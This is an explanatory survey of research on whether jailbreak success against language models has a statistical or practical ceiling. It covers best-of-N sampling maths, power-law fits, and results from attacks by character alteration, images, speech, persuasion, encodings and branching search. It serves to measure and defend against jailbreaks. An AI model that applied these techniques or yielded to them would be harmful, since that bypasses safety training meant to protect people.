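# The statistical and practical ceiling of jailbreaks on frontier language models

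## What it means for jailbreaks to have a ceiling

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. That writing covers chemistry, computer security and other subjects where knowledge can be used to cause harm, so developers then add safety training. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. For harmful requests, they usually prefer a refusal.

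Safety training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests but doesn't guarantee that it will, and attackers have found many ways around it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of them, including translation into less widely used languages, fictional framing, persuasion and automated searches for strings of characters that weaken refusal. Some jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) counts a jailbreak as universal if it draws detailed and specific answers to "the vast majority of queries" in a domain, which means the model behaves much as if it had no safeguards.

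Some jailbreak has worked on nearly every safety-trained model, but it is less clear what happens when an attacker fails and keeps trying. The attacker's success rate might level off below 100%, which would put some harmful requests permanently out of their reach, or it might keep rising but take increasing effort. Telling these apart first requires knowing what testers count as a success and why trying again should help.

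### How testers count successes

In a typical test, a researcher takes a list of harmful requests, applies an attack to each and collects the model's replies. An attempt is one adversarial prompt and the one reply it gets. A judge then decides whether the reply counts as a successful jailbreak. The judge may be a person, a simple program that looks for stock refusal phrases, or another language model following written instructions. Most judges return yes or no, so they have to count a partial answer as one or the other. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used three labels: refusal, compliance, and a partial answer that gives limited information with warnings attached.

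The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of requests in the test set on which the attack succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because it suggests the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of ten requests and gets exactly one success on each. Only 1% of the attempts succeeded, but if the tester counts a request as broken after any success, the ASR is 100%.

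A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts behind it. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) define ASR@N as the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. ASR@1 is the ordinary single-attempt score. In the previous example, the same attack on the same model has an ASR@1 of around 1% and an ASR@100 of 100%.

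### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. If 99% of the probability after a harmful request lies on openings that lead to a refusal and 1% on openings that lead to an answer, about one in a hundred people who send that request will see the beginning of an answer. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, the reply tends to continue as it began.

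A setting called temperature controls how readily the model picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the reply should be identical every time, but small rounding differences in the hardware can change it. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models (which anyone can download) at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Depending on the model, the label on the replies changed at least once over the 20 runs for 18–28% of the requests. At temperature 0 the figure was still 5–12%, though some of that came from the judge labelling similar replies differently.

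These numbers do not mean that anyone can get answers to a quarter of dangerous requests by asking twice, because a label can also change when a model moves from refusal to a partial answer. In the model that Larsen examined most closely, responses varied most for requests about copyright, where it is debatable whether compliance does harm, and hardly varied for requests about self-harm. All four models are also far smaller than frontier models.

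*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested whether prompts that had jailbroken a model once would do so again. The study covered six commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the same prompts were sent again at temperature 1, they worked only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model.

The wording of the prompt also affects the outcome, because the probability of each token depends on the text before it. Some of this sensitivity has little to do with meaning. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that replacing a single word in a harmful request made small open-weight models refuse less often, while their replies became only slightly more harmful. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports a similar effect for grammar. The sentence forms that drew the most refusals of harmful requests also drew the most needless refusals of harmless ones. Varying the prompt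 therefore adds a second source of chance to the random draw of tokens. Best-of-N sampling, the method that Hughes and colleagues tested, uses both. The attacker repeats a request in randomly varied forms up to N times, and the request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds.

### The arithmetic of one request

For a single harmful request and a fixed attack, model and judge, the per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. A stronger attack, a retrained model or a more lenient judge would each give the same request a different p.

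If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent and p stays the same, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success and 299 for a 95% chance. If p = 0, the chance of success stays at zero however many attempts the attacker makes.

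| Per-attempt probability p | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each tenfold cut in p multiplies the necessary attempts by about ten, which is a real gain for a defender but only delays success. In the bottom row, where p is zero, no number of attempts will succeed, but a short test cannot distinguish that row from the one above. With p at 0.01%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will see only refusals 99 times out of 100. Small but nonzero values of p do occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often individual prompts drew a given behaviour from a model and found many with probabilities below 1% but above zero, including jailbreak prompts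 that had looked like failures.

The formula describes the simplest case, in which the attacker learns nothing between attempts and nobody stops them. Both assumptions can fail. An adaptive attack, which changes in response to the model's earlier answers or to a known defence, may raise p over successive attempts. A provider that bans the account after a run of suspicious prompts ends the series early.

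### Three questions in one word

People who ask whether jailbreaks have a ceiling may be asking about any of three things.

A statistical ceiling is a level below 100% that ASR@N never passes for a given attack, however large N becomes. In the simple case above, it depends only on how many requests have p = 0. If 8 requests in a test set of 100 have p = 0 and the other 92 have a positive p, ASR@N approaches 92% as N grows but never passes it. Another attack may have a positive p on some or all of those 8 requests, and so have a higher ceiling or none.

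The practical ceiling is the success rate an attacker can reach within a realistic budget of money, time and accounts. For a given attack, it is at most the level ASR@N approaches with unlimited attempts, and it may be far lower. Suppose that for one model, each attempt at any request in a test set has a one in a million chance p of succeeding. This model has no statistical ceiling, since ASR@N approaches 100%, but an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts per request will break only about 1% of them. Suppose that for a second model, 90% of requests succeed within twenty attempts and the rest never do. The second model has a statistical ceiling of 90% but gives much worse protection.

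Evaluators who work on frontier models mostly report on the practical ceiling. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reported universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested, although the expert time needed to find them was rising for some models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. A defence can do very well on such measures while its statistical ceiling remains at 100%, or unknown.

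Neither kind of ceiling accounts for yield, which is how useful the content of a successful jailbreak is to the attacker. Studies differ in how much yield they require to count a jailbreak as successful. Hughes and colleagues counted any reply with information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needs detailed and correct answers to most of the questions along the way. The answers also have to be reliable, because a non-expert usually cannot check them. An attack that extracts one usable paragraph per thousand attempts may reach an ASR@N of 100% without giving a non-expert enough help.

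AI developers have begun to grade jailbreaks with this in mind. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a draft severity framework in 2026. That November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had proposed rating each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, how widely it applies and how easy it is to deploy.

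### From one attempt to many

For years, most safety tests sent each prompt only once. Larsen attributes this to an unstated assumption that one reply represents the model's behaviour. Cost must have played a part too, because making 1,000 attempts on each of 200 requests means generating and judging 200,000 replies. A single attempt is still the right measure for some purposes, such as estimating how often a model will fail a person who asks once and takes the answer.

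An attacker may lose little by failing, can use software to send thousands of attempts, and may need only one success. Feng and colleagues argue that single-attempt and low-budget tests therefore understate the risk. Even without a determined attacker, the tests would be misleading because of their scale. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day.

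The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the effect of repeated attempts on agent hijacking, a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five malicious tasks on which attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the staff made 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%. The model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024, and hijacking is not jailbreaking, but the effect of retrying does not depend on the model or the type of attack.

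The newest models are still given single-attempt scores. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 1.4% for chemical misuse and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%. Each score is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The gap between them is useful to know, but models with the same 1.4% average can differ greatly in how well they resist repeated attempts. If every request had a 1.4% chance of success on each attempt, an attacker with 100 attempts per request would break about 76% of requests. If 1.4% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the attacker would break only 1.4% of them, even with a million attempts at each.

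## Why success rises with repeated attempts, and when it would stop

Some requests in a test set break easily and others hardly at all, so each has its own per-attempt success probability p. A single request with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of breaking within N attempts, and ASR@N is the average of that chance over all the requests:

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N]

E means the average over requests. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N attempts at a request fail, so E[(1 − p)^N] is the expected share of requests for which every attempt fails.

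The formula still assumes that attempts on the same request are independent. Feng and colleagues treat every attempt as a fresh draw of the adversarial prompt, the model's reply and the judge's verdict. p is then an average over all the wordings an attack can produce, so it is zero only if none of them has any chance of working. Near-identical attempts are not independent, and they usually raise the success rate less than the formula predicts.

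### A ceiling in three requests

Take a test set of just three requests, with p = 10%, p = 0.1% and p = 0.

| Attempts per request | Chance of breaking: p = 10% | p = 0.1% | p = 0 | ASR@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0 | 22% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0 | 37% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0 | 54% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0 | 67% |

By 100 attempts the easiest request has almost certainly broken, and nearly all of the increase after that comes from the second request. ASR@N approaches two thirds but can never exceed it, because no other request can break.

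This ceiling depends on the test set as well as on the model. Dropping the third request would remove the ceiling, and adding another request with p = 0 would lower it to 50%. A test of only 100 attempts per request would not reveal the ceiling, because the second request would usually be unbroken too.

The average p in this set is 3.4%. If all three requests had that p, ASR@100 would be about 97% instead of 37%. For any number of attempts above one, a set of requests with different values of p has a lower ASR@N than a set in which every request has the average value. The easy requests raise the average, but once an attempt on one of them succeeds, further attempts on it add nothing to ASR@N.

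### Why the average falls more slowly than its parts

For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, so each additional 100 attempts cut it by the same factor. If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is 37% after 100 attempts, 13% after 200 and 5% after 300.

The average failure rate over many requests can fall much more slowly than the failure rate on a single request. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the Best-of-N data that Hughes and colleagues had collected on 159 harmful requests. On each request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the arithmetic requires. For most of the models, however, the average over all the requests followed a power law. After N attempts, the share of requests still unbroken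 was roughly proportional to N^(−b), where b is the tail exponent. Under a power law, each further cut by the same factor requires multiplying the number of attempts, for example by ten, rather than adding a fixed number, such as a hundred.

For GPT-4o the fitted exponent was 0.395, so each tenfold increase in attempts left about 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. The exponents for the other commercial models ran from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where a tenfold increase left about 55%, to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini, where it left about 32%. (Strictly, the fits are to the negative logarithm of the ASR, which is close to the unbroken share only once the ASR is high.)

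A made-up test set shows how exponential curves can add up to a power law. Suppose that 60% of the requests have p = 10%, 60% of the rest have p = 1%, 60% of what is then left have p = 0.1%, and so on without end. A few dozen attempts break nearly all of the first group, and each later group takes ten times as many attempts as the one before. The unbroken share of each group falls exponentially, but each tenfold increase in attempts gets through only one more group, so 40% of the previously unbroken requests remain. The tail exponent of this set is 0.398, almost the same as the one for GPT-4o.

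The same reasoning applies when p varies continuously across requests. After N attempts, a request with p = 10/N has almost no chance of remaining unbroken (about 0.005%), while one with p = 1/N has a 37% chance and one with p = 0.1/N has a 90% chance. The unbroken requests are therefore mostly those with p below about 1/N, and the shape of the curve at large N depends on how many requests have p close to zero. The other requests, including those that determine the single-attempt score, have little effect on the curve at that point.

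Schaeffer and colleagues proved two theorems about this. In the first, if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unbroken share falls as N^(−b) for large N. The second is the converse, which holds under some mild conditions, including that no fixed share of the requests sits at exactly p = 0. Because it assumes this, the second theorem describes the shape of the tail in test sets that have no ceiling, and is not evidence that a given test set has none.

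An exponent of 1 means that the density levels off at a positive value as p approaches zero, as it does when p is spread evenly between 0 and 10%. The exponents fitted to the commercial models are all well below 1, so the density keeps rising as p approaches zero, and very hard requests are common.

Because the tail is separate from the average, an attack can do worse than another at first and still overtake it. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that randomly changes the letters of a request and one that uses a model trained to write adversarial text. The random changes did worse on a single attempt but were ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts per request, they had succeeded on about 93% of the test set, compared with 75% for the trained model.

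The reason so many models have tails of this shape is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build test sets deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about neat curves than messy ones. If the first conjecture is right, the exponent partly reflects how the test set's builders chose the 159 requests. Feng and colleagues likewise treat their fitted values as properties of one test set under one attack, model and judge, rather than as constants of the model.

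### The Beta case in numbers

The formula becomes easy to work with if p follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The first parameter controls how the requests are spread near p = 0, and the second controls how they are spread near p = 1.

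To find the unbroken share, multiply this density by (1 − p)^N and add up over all values of p. The multiplication only changes the power of (1 − p), from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the result is the ratio of two such constants:

E[(1 − p)^N] = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

These constants can be expressed through the gamma function, Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N the ratio simplifies, and

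ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

The tail exponent is α. Levi (2024) derived the same result for repeated attempts at mathematics and coding problems in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, and Feng and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks. They chose the Beta distribution largely because it simplifies the algebra, though they also checked it against their data.

One of the cases that Feng and colleagues simulated has α = 0.4 and β = 4. Its average p is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. About 30% of the requests have p below 1%, 12% have p below 0.1% and 5% have p below 0.01%, but none has p equal to zero. The constant in front of N^(−α) is Γ(4.4)/Γ(4), or about 1.69, so

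ASR@N ≈ 1 − 1.69 · N^(−0.4)

This gives roughly 73% at 100 attempts per request, 89% at 1,000 and 96% at 10,000. The approximation is within half a percentage point of the exact value by 100 attempts, but useless for very small N. Reaching 99% takes about 370,000 attempts per request, and reaching 99.9% takes about 117 million. ASR@N has no ceiling here, but each further tenfold cut in the share of requests still unbroken takes more than 300 times as many attempts.

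If every request had the average p of 9%, 49 attempts would be enough to raise the chance of success above 99%. Feng and colleagues point out that this calculation applies to an attacker who picks a new request at random for every attempt and is satisfied with any success. That attacker has a 9% chance each time and is almost certain to get something within 100 attempts. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular request follows the slower curve, because that request may be one of the hard ones.

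The more failed attempts a request has survived, the more likely it is to be a hard one. In this example, the first attempt at a request has a 9% chance of succeeding. After 100 failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is about 0.4%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.04%. The chance falls because the easy requests have mostly broken by then, leaving the ones that were hard from the start. The model has not become any safer, since each request's p stays the same.

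### What happens at the safest end

The Beta distribution is only one possible shape. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a more general theorem that requires only the distribution of requests at the safest end of the range.

They work with the chance that an attempt fails, 1 − p. Call the largest value that this can approach across the requests e^(−μ). If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, the largest value is 1 and μ = 0. If the safest request still has some probability p_min of breaking, μ is positive and, for small probabilities, almost equal to p_min. The theorem then assumes that the share of requests whose failure chance lies within a small fraction ε of the maximum is about c · ε^ν. A large ν means that very few requests are nearly as safe as the safest, and a small ν means that many are. Under this assumption,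 for large N,

1 − ASR@N ≈ c · Γ(ν + 1) · e^(−μN) · N^(−ν)

The long-run shape of the curve depends on whether μ and ν are zero.

If μ is above zero, even the safest request has some chance of being broken on each attempt, and the exponential factor e^(−μN) eventually dominates. If no request has p below 0.1%, for example, the factor is about 0.9 at 100 attempts and makes little difference. It falls to 0.37 at 1,000 attempts and about 0.00005 at 10,000, by which point practically every request has been broken. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model in the data Schaeffer and colleagues studied, behaved this way. Its ASR rose faster than any power law because all 159 requests could be broken within the testing budget, which left no tail of very hard ones.

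If μ is zero and ν is above zero, the exponential factor equals 1. Some requests then have p arbitrarily close to zero, though none has p of exactly zero, and the unbroken share falls as a power law with tail exponent ν. The Beta case is an example, with ν = α = 0.4 and c about 1.90. Multiplying c by Γ(1.4) gives the earlier constant, 1.69.

If both are zero, the right-hand side no longer depends on N. The condition on ε then means that a fixed share c of the requests has a failure chance of exactly 1, so p = 0 for each. The unbroken share settles at c, and ASR@N levels off at 1 − c. In the three-request example, c is one third, so the ceiling is 67%.

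The values of μ and ν depend on both the attack and the model. Halder and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, with and without strings of text that an automated search had found to weaken refusal. The curve was close to a power law without the strings but fell much faster with them. Halder and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that even the safest requests carried some risk under the attack, but Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attributes the change to the limited size of the test set.

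Biroli's objection rests on a mathematical fact about averages, which holds whatever the data show. Every finite test set has a hardest request, the one with the lowest p. If that p is positive, then once N is well above 1/p, the unbroken share is almost entirely the chance that this one request has survived, which falls exponentially. If it is zero, the curve levels off instead. On a real test set, a power law can therefore describe only the middle part of the curve, though that part may be long. A set of 159 requests drawn from the Beta distribution above would on average contain one with p below about one in 1.6 million, so the power law could continue for hundreds of thousands of attempts.

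### Exactly zero and nearly zero

A test set can mix requests that the attack can never break with others that differ widely in difficulty. Feng and colleagues describe this by assigning p = 0 to a share π of the requests and a Beta distribution to the rest. Statisticians know the combination as a zero-inflated Beta distribution, which *Inflated Beta Distributions* (2007) defines as a Beta curve with an extra lump of probability at zero. The whole curve shrinks by the same proportion:

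ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) · (1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α))

As N grows, the second bracket approaches 1 and ASR@N approaches 1 − π. Levi's model for mathematics and coding has a similar factor for the highest success rate a language model can reach in any number of attempts.

The table compares three test sets. In the third, 5% of requests have p = 0 and the rest follow the same Beta distribution as before.

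| Requests in the test set | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with p = 9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Beta, α = 0.4, β = 4 | 73% | 89% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| The same Beta, with 5% at p = 0 | 70% | 85% | 91% | 94% | 95% |

ASR@N for the second and third test sets differs by only a few percentage points over the range that most experiments cover, and it is still rising at 10,000 attempts in both. Only the third set has a statistical ceiling. A slowing curve is therefore not by itself evidence of a ceiling, because variation between requests slows the curve in both sets.

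If attempts are independent, the statistical ceiling therefore depends on whether p is exactly zero for any request. Feng and colleagues suggest a few ways this might happen: a refusal that the model gives every time, a filter that always blocks the request or the answer, or software that restricts which tokens the model may produce. Each would have to work every time, on every wording that the attack can generate.

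The statistical ceiling disappears if every request has some chance of success, however small. If the 5% of requests in the last row of the table had p of one in a billion instead of zero, the limit would be 100%, but the other figures in that row would stay the same. An attacker would need about 690 million attempts for an even chance of breaking a given one of those requests.

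## Experiments with thousands of repeated attempts

Hughes and colleagues ran the experiment that supplied the data for the power laws. They published the results in December 2024 and presented them at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025. The 159 requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing language models. Each is a direct request for something harmful, and none concerns copyright.

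For each request, a program made random changes to the characters, sent the result to a model at temperature 1 and passed the reply to a judge, GPT-4o. It stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. The altered text stayed readable. The program did not use failed attempts to choose later changes, so the attempts on any one request are close to independent, as the formula for ASR@N assumes. The researchers then read every reply GPT-4o had flagged, because even an accurate judge will make some mistakes over thousands of replies.

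| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

By comparison, sending the plain request once worked for one of the 159 test requests (0.6%) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two Gemini models were the most resistant even though Hughes and colleagues had switched off Google's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

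On the Claude and GPT models, 53–71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within the first 100 attempts, compared with only 22–30% on the Gemini models. The attack success rate was still rising on all six models at the end of the run. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts raised it by 8 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, 22 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and between 8 and 22 for the other four.

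Requests that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. Repeat runs on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds gave 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from different models matched almost as closely as rankings from repeat runs on the same model. This supports the idea that each request has its own p. The number of attempts needed for a given request still often varied by a factor of ten or more between runs.

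### The fitted power law

Hughes and colleagues summarised each curve with the formula

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

The left-hand side is zero when the attack has succeeded on every request, and it grows as the ASR falls. The number a sets how high the curve starts, and b is the tail exponent. The formula gives a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The table above allows a rough check of the power law, under which each tenfold increase in attempts should shrink −log(ASR) by a constant factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) is 0.89 at 100 attempts, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000 (using natural logarithms), so each step leaves about 53% of the previous value. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the values are 2.20, 1.22 and 0.70, and each step leaves 56–57%. GPT-4o's curve bends downwards at large N, so attacks on it succeed slightly more often than its power law predicts.

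Many of the models had similar values of b but very different values of a. Gemini 1.5 Pro was therefore much harder to jailbreak than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every N in the table, yet extra attempts reduced −log(ASR) at nearly the same rate for both. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the ASR for text at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

The formula cannot produce a statistical ceiling below 100%. For any positive b, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the ASR approaches 100%. A good fit up to 10,000 attempts shows that the ASR kept rising over that range, but the 100% limit comes from the choice of formula.

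### Two apparent plateaus

The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B seemed to level off. For Claude 3 Opus, −log(ASR) fell to 39% of its previous value between 100 and 1,000 attempts, but only to 48% between 1,000 and 10,000. Since 12 of the 159 requests still had no successful jailbreak after 10,000 attempts, this looks like the beginning of a ceiling.

Hughes and colleagues attribute it to their own grading. The program stopped working on a request as soon as the judge flagged a reply. If the researchers later decided that the reply was harmless, they recorded the request as unbroken, but the program never used the remaining attempts. On the graph, such a request looks the same as one with p = 0, even if the next attempt would have succeeded. The 92% for Claude 3 Opus is therefore a lower bound on what all 10,000 attempts would have achieved. The regrading may also explain why Hughes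 and colleagues report 94% for Llama 3 8B, while Schaeffer and colleagues, working from the same experiment, describe all 159 requests as breakable.

Hughes and colleagues suggested from these trends that the method "may eventually jailbreak any target request". They added that confirming this would require much larger N and a way to keep false alarms from ending runs early. Their caution is justified, because after 10,000 attempts each, 35 requests had still failed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Apart from any that regrading had cut short, those requests probably have a low p, but the experiment cannot distinguish a p of one in 50,000 from a p of zero.

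Some requests that failed under one version of the attack succeeded under another. Hughes and colleagues also put a fixed jailbreak text, which they had found by other means, in front of every altered request. With 6,000 attempts per request, this raised the ASR from 74% to 89% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 58% to 94% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a version of the test that used images, the ASR on Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 45% to 100%, so all the requests that had looked resistant, more than half of the test set, succeeded.

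### Images, speech and hardened models

The image and speech tests used the same 159 requests, with up to 7,200 attempts at each. For images, the program wrote the request into a picture and varied its appearance. For speech, it varied the sound of a recording.

| Model | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | – |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 33% | – |
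| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 25% | 59% |

(The speech figure for GPT-4o is for its separate real-time voice version.)

Images were the least effective route on every model, and speech was more effective than text on both Gemini models. The same kind of attack on the same model can have success rates more than 30 percentage points apart, depending on whether the request arrives as text, image or speech. An attacker can choose the route, so a low success rate on one gives little protection if another is open.

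Hughes and colleagues also attacked two models with extra protection. One was a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a form of training meant to disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. The attack succeeded on 52% of the requests after 10,000 attempts, compared with 94% for the ordinary Llama model. The ranking of requests by difficulty also matched the other models' rankings less closely, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that the training changed which requests were hard as well as how hard they were.

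The other was Cygnet, a commercial model from Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences. The standard attack, with up to 6,000 attempts per request, succeeded on only 5% of the test set. That was not a ceiling for the model, because the figure rose to 67% when the researchers also changed its standing instructions. In 90% of the replies that the judge flagged, Cygnet's defence had detected the problem and cut the reply short, but only after some harmful text had come out.

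In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Hughes and colleagues add that the method works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

### How much the wording matters

Hughes and colleagues sent each request unaltered 500 times at temperature 1 and compared the results with those from 500 altered versions, to separate the effect of the wording from that of random token sampling.

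On Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as plain repetition. Plain repetition succeeded on 3% to 19% of the test set, and the altered versions on 23% to 66%. The difference was even larger with images for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never gave a harmful reply to the unaltered pictures.

For most of these models, most of the useful variation between attempts came from the wording rather than the temperature. At temperature 0, repeating the plain text request gained almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, but altered versions still worked. Their final ASR on text was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus, though it was 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A test that repeats the plain request may therefore level off at a success rate that is a poor measure of the model's resistance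 to other attacks.

Prompts that had succeeded once usually failed when sent again, whether they used text, images or speech. Hughes and colleagues found that repeating a successful prompt worked about 20% of the time overall. At temperature 1, the average success rates were 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech.

Some arithmetic shows what a figure like 20% implies. Let q be the chance that one particular wording succeeds, so that p is the average of q over all the wordings the attack can produce. A wording that has just succeeded is more likely than most to have a high q. Its expected chance of succeeding again is

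E[q²] / E[q]

where E is now the average over wordings. Take a request with p = 1%. If every wording had the same 1% chance, a successful prompt would work again only 1% of the time. If one wording in a hundred always worked and the others never did, it would work again every time. A figure of 20% would result if 5% of the wordings each had a 20% chance and the rest had none. Finding a successful prompt thus takes some luck with the wording and then more luck with the reply.

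The results at temperature 0 are consistent with this explanation. That setting removes most of the second kind of luck, and the prompts split into two groups, one that nearly always worked again and one that almost never did.

Hughes and colleagues looked for a feature shared by the successful wordings and found none. The alterations that worked had no clear connection to the content of the request. When the researchers showed the models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts, the models could not identify what distinguished the two either. An attacker who gets past a refusal this way therefore learns little that helps with the next request, unlike an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak.

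### Repeated attempts on newer models

The developers have since replaced all the commercial models in the experiment. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test with anything near 10,000 attempts per request on a current flagship such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Feng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts per request on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, which is closer to the original experiment than most later work. Evidence on larger and newer models comes from runs with fewer attempts, and much of it concerns a different kind of attack.

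*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests, which covers three Anthropic models from 2026 and 7,826 harmful requests. Another language model, with its refusals removed, wrote the prompts for most of the attacks. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed it was harmful.

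| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search, revised after each reply | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Step-by-step rewriting after each refusal | 7.7% | 4.7% | – |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

The first two rows give the share of requests for which a search of possibly many prompts succeeded. Step-by-step rewriting allowed up to 96 prompts per request, though Franco ran it on only part of the test set. The last row gives the share of individual attempts that succeeded, with six disguises for each request.

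These rates are far below the 41% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached in 100 attempts, but the requests, attacks and judges all differ, so the gap does not measure how much the models have improved. The newest model, Fable 5.1, was jailbroken more often than Fable 5 under both attacks that Franco ran on it, but a newer attacking model wrote the prompts in that round, which may explain some of the difference. Fable 5 also scored low in the branching search in large part because it returned no reply to 44% of the attempts. Among prompts that got a reply, the success rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

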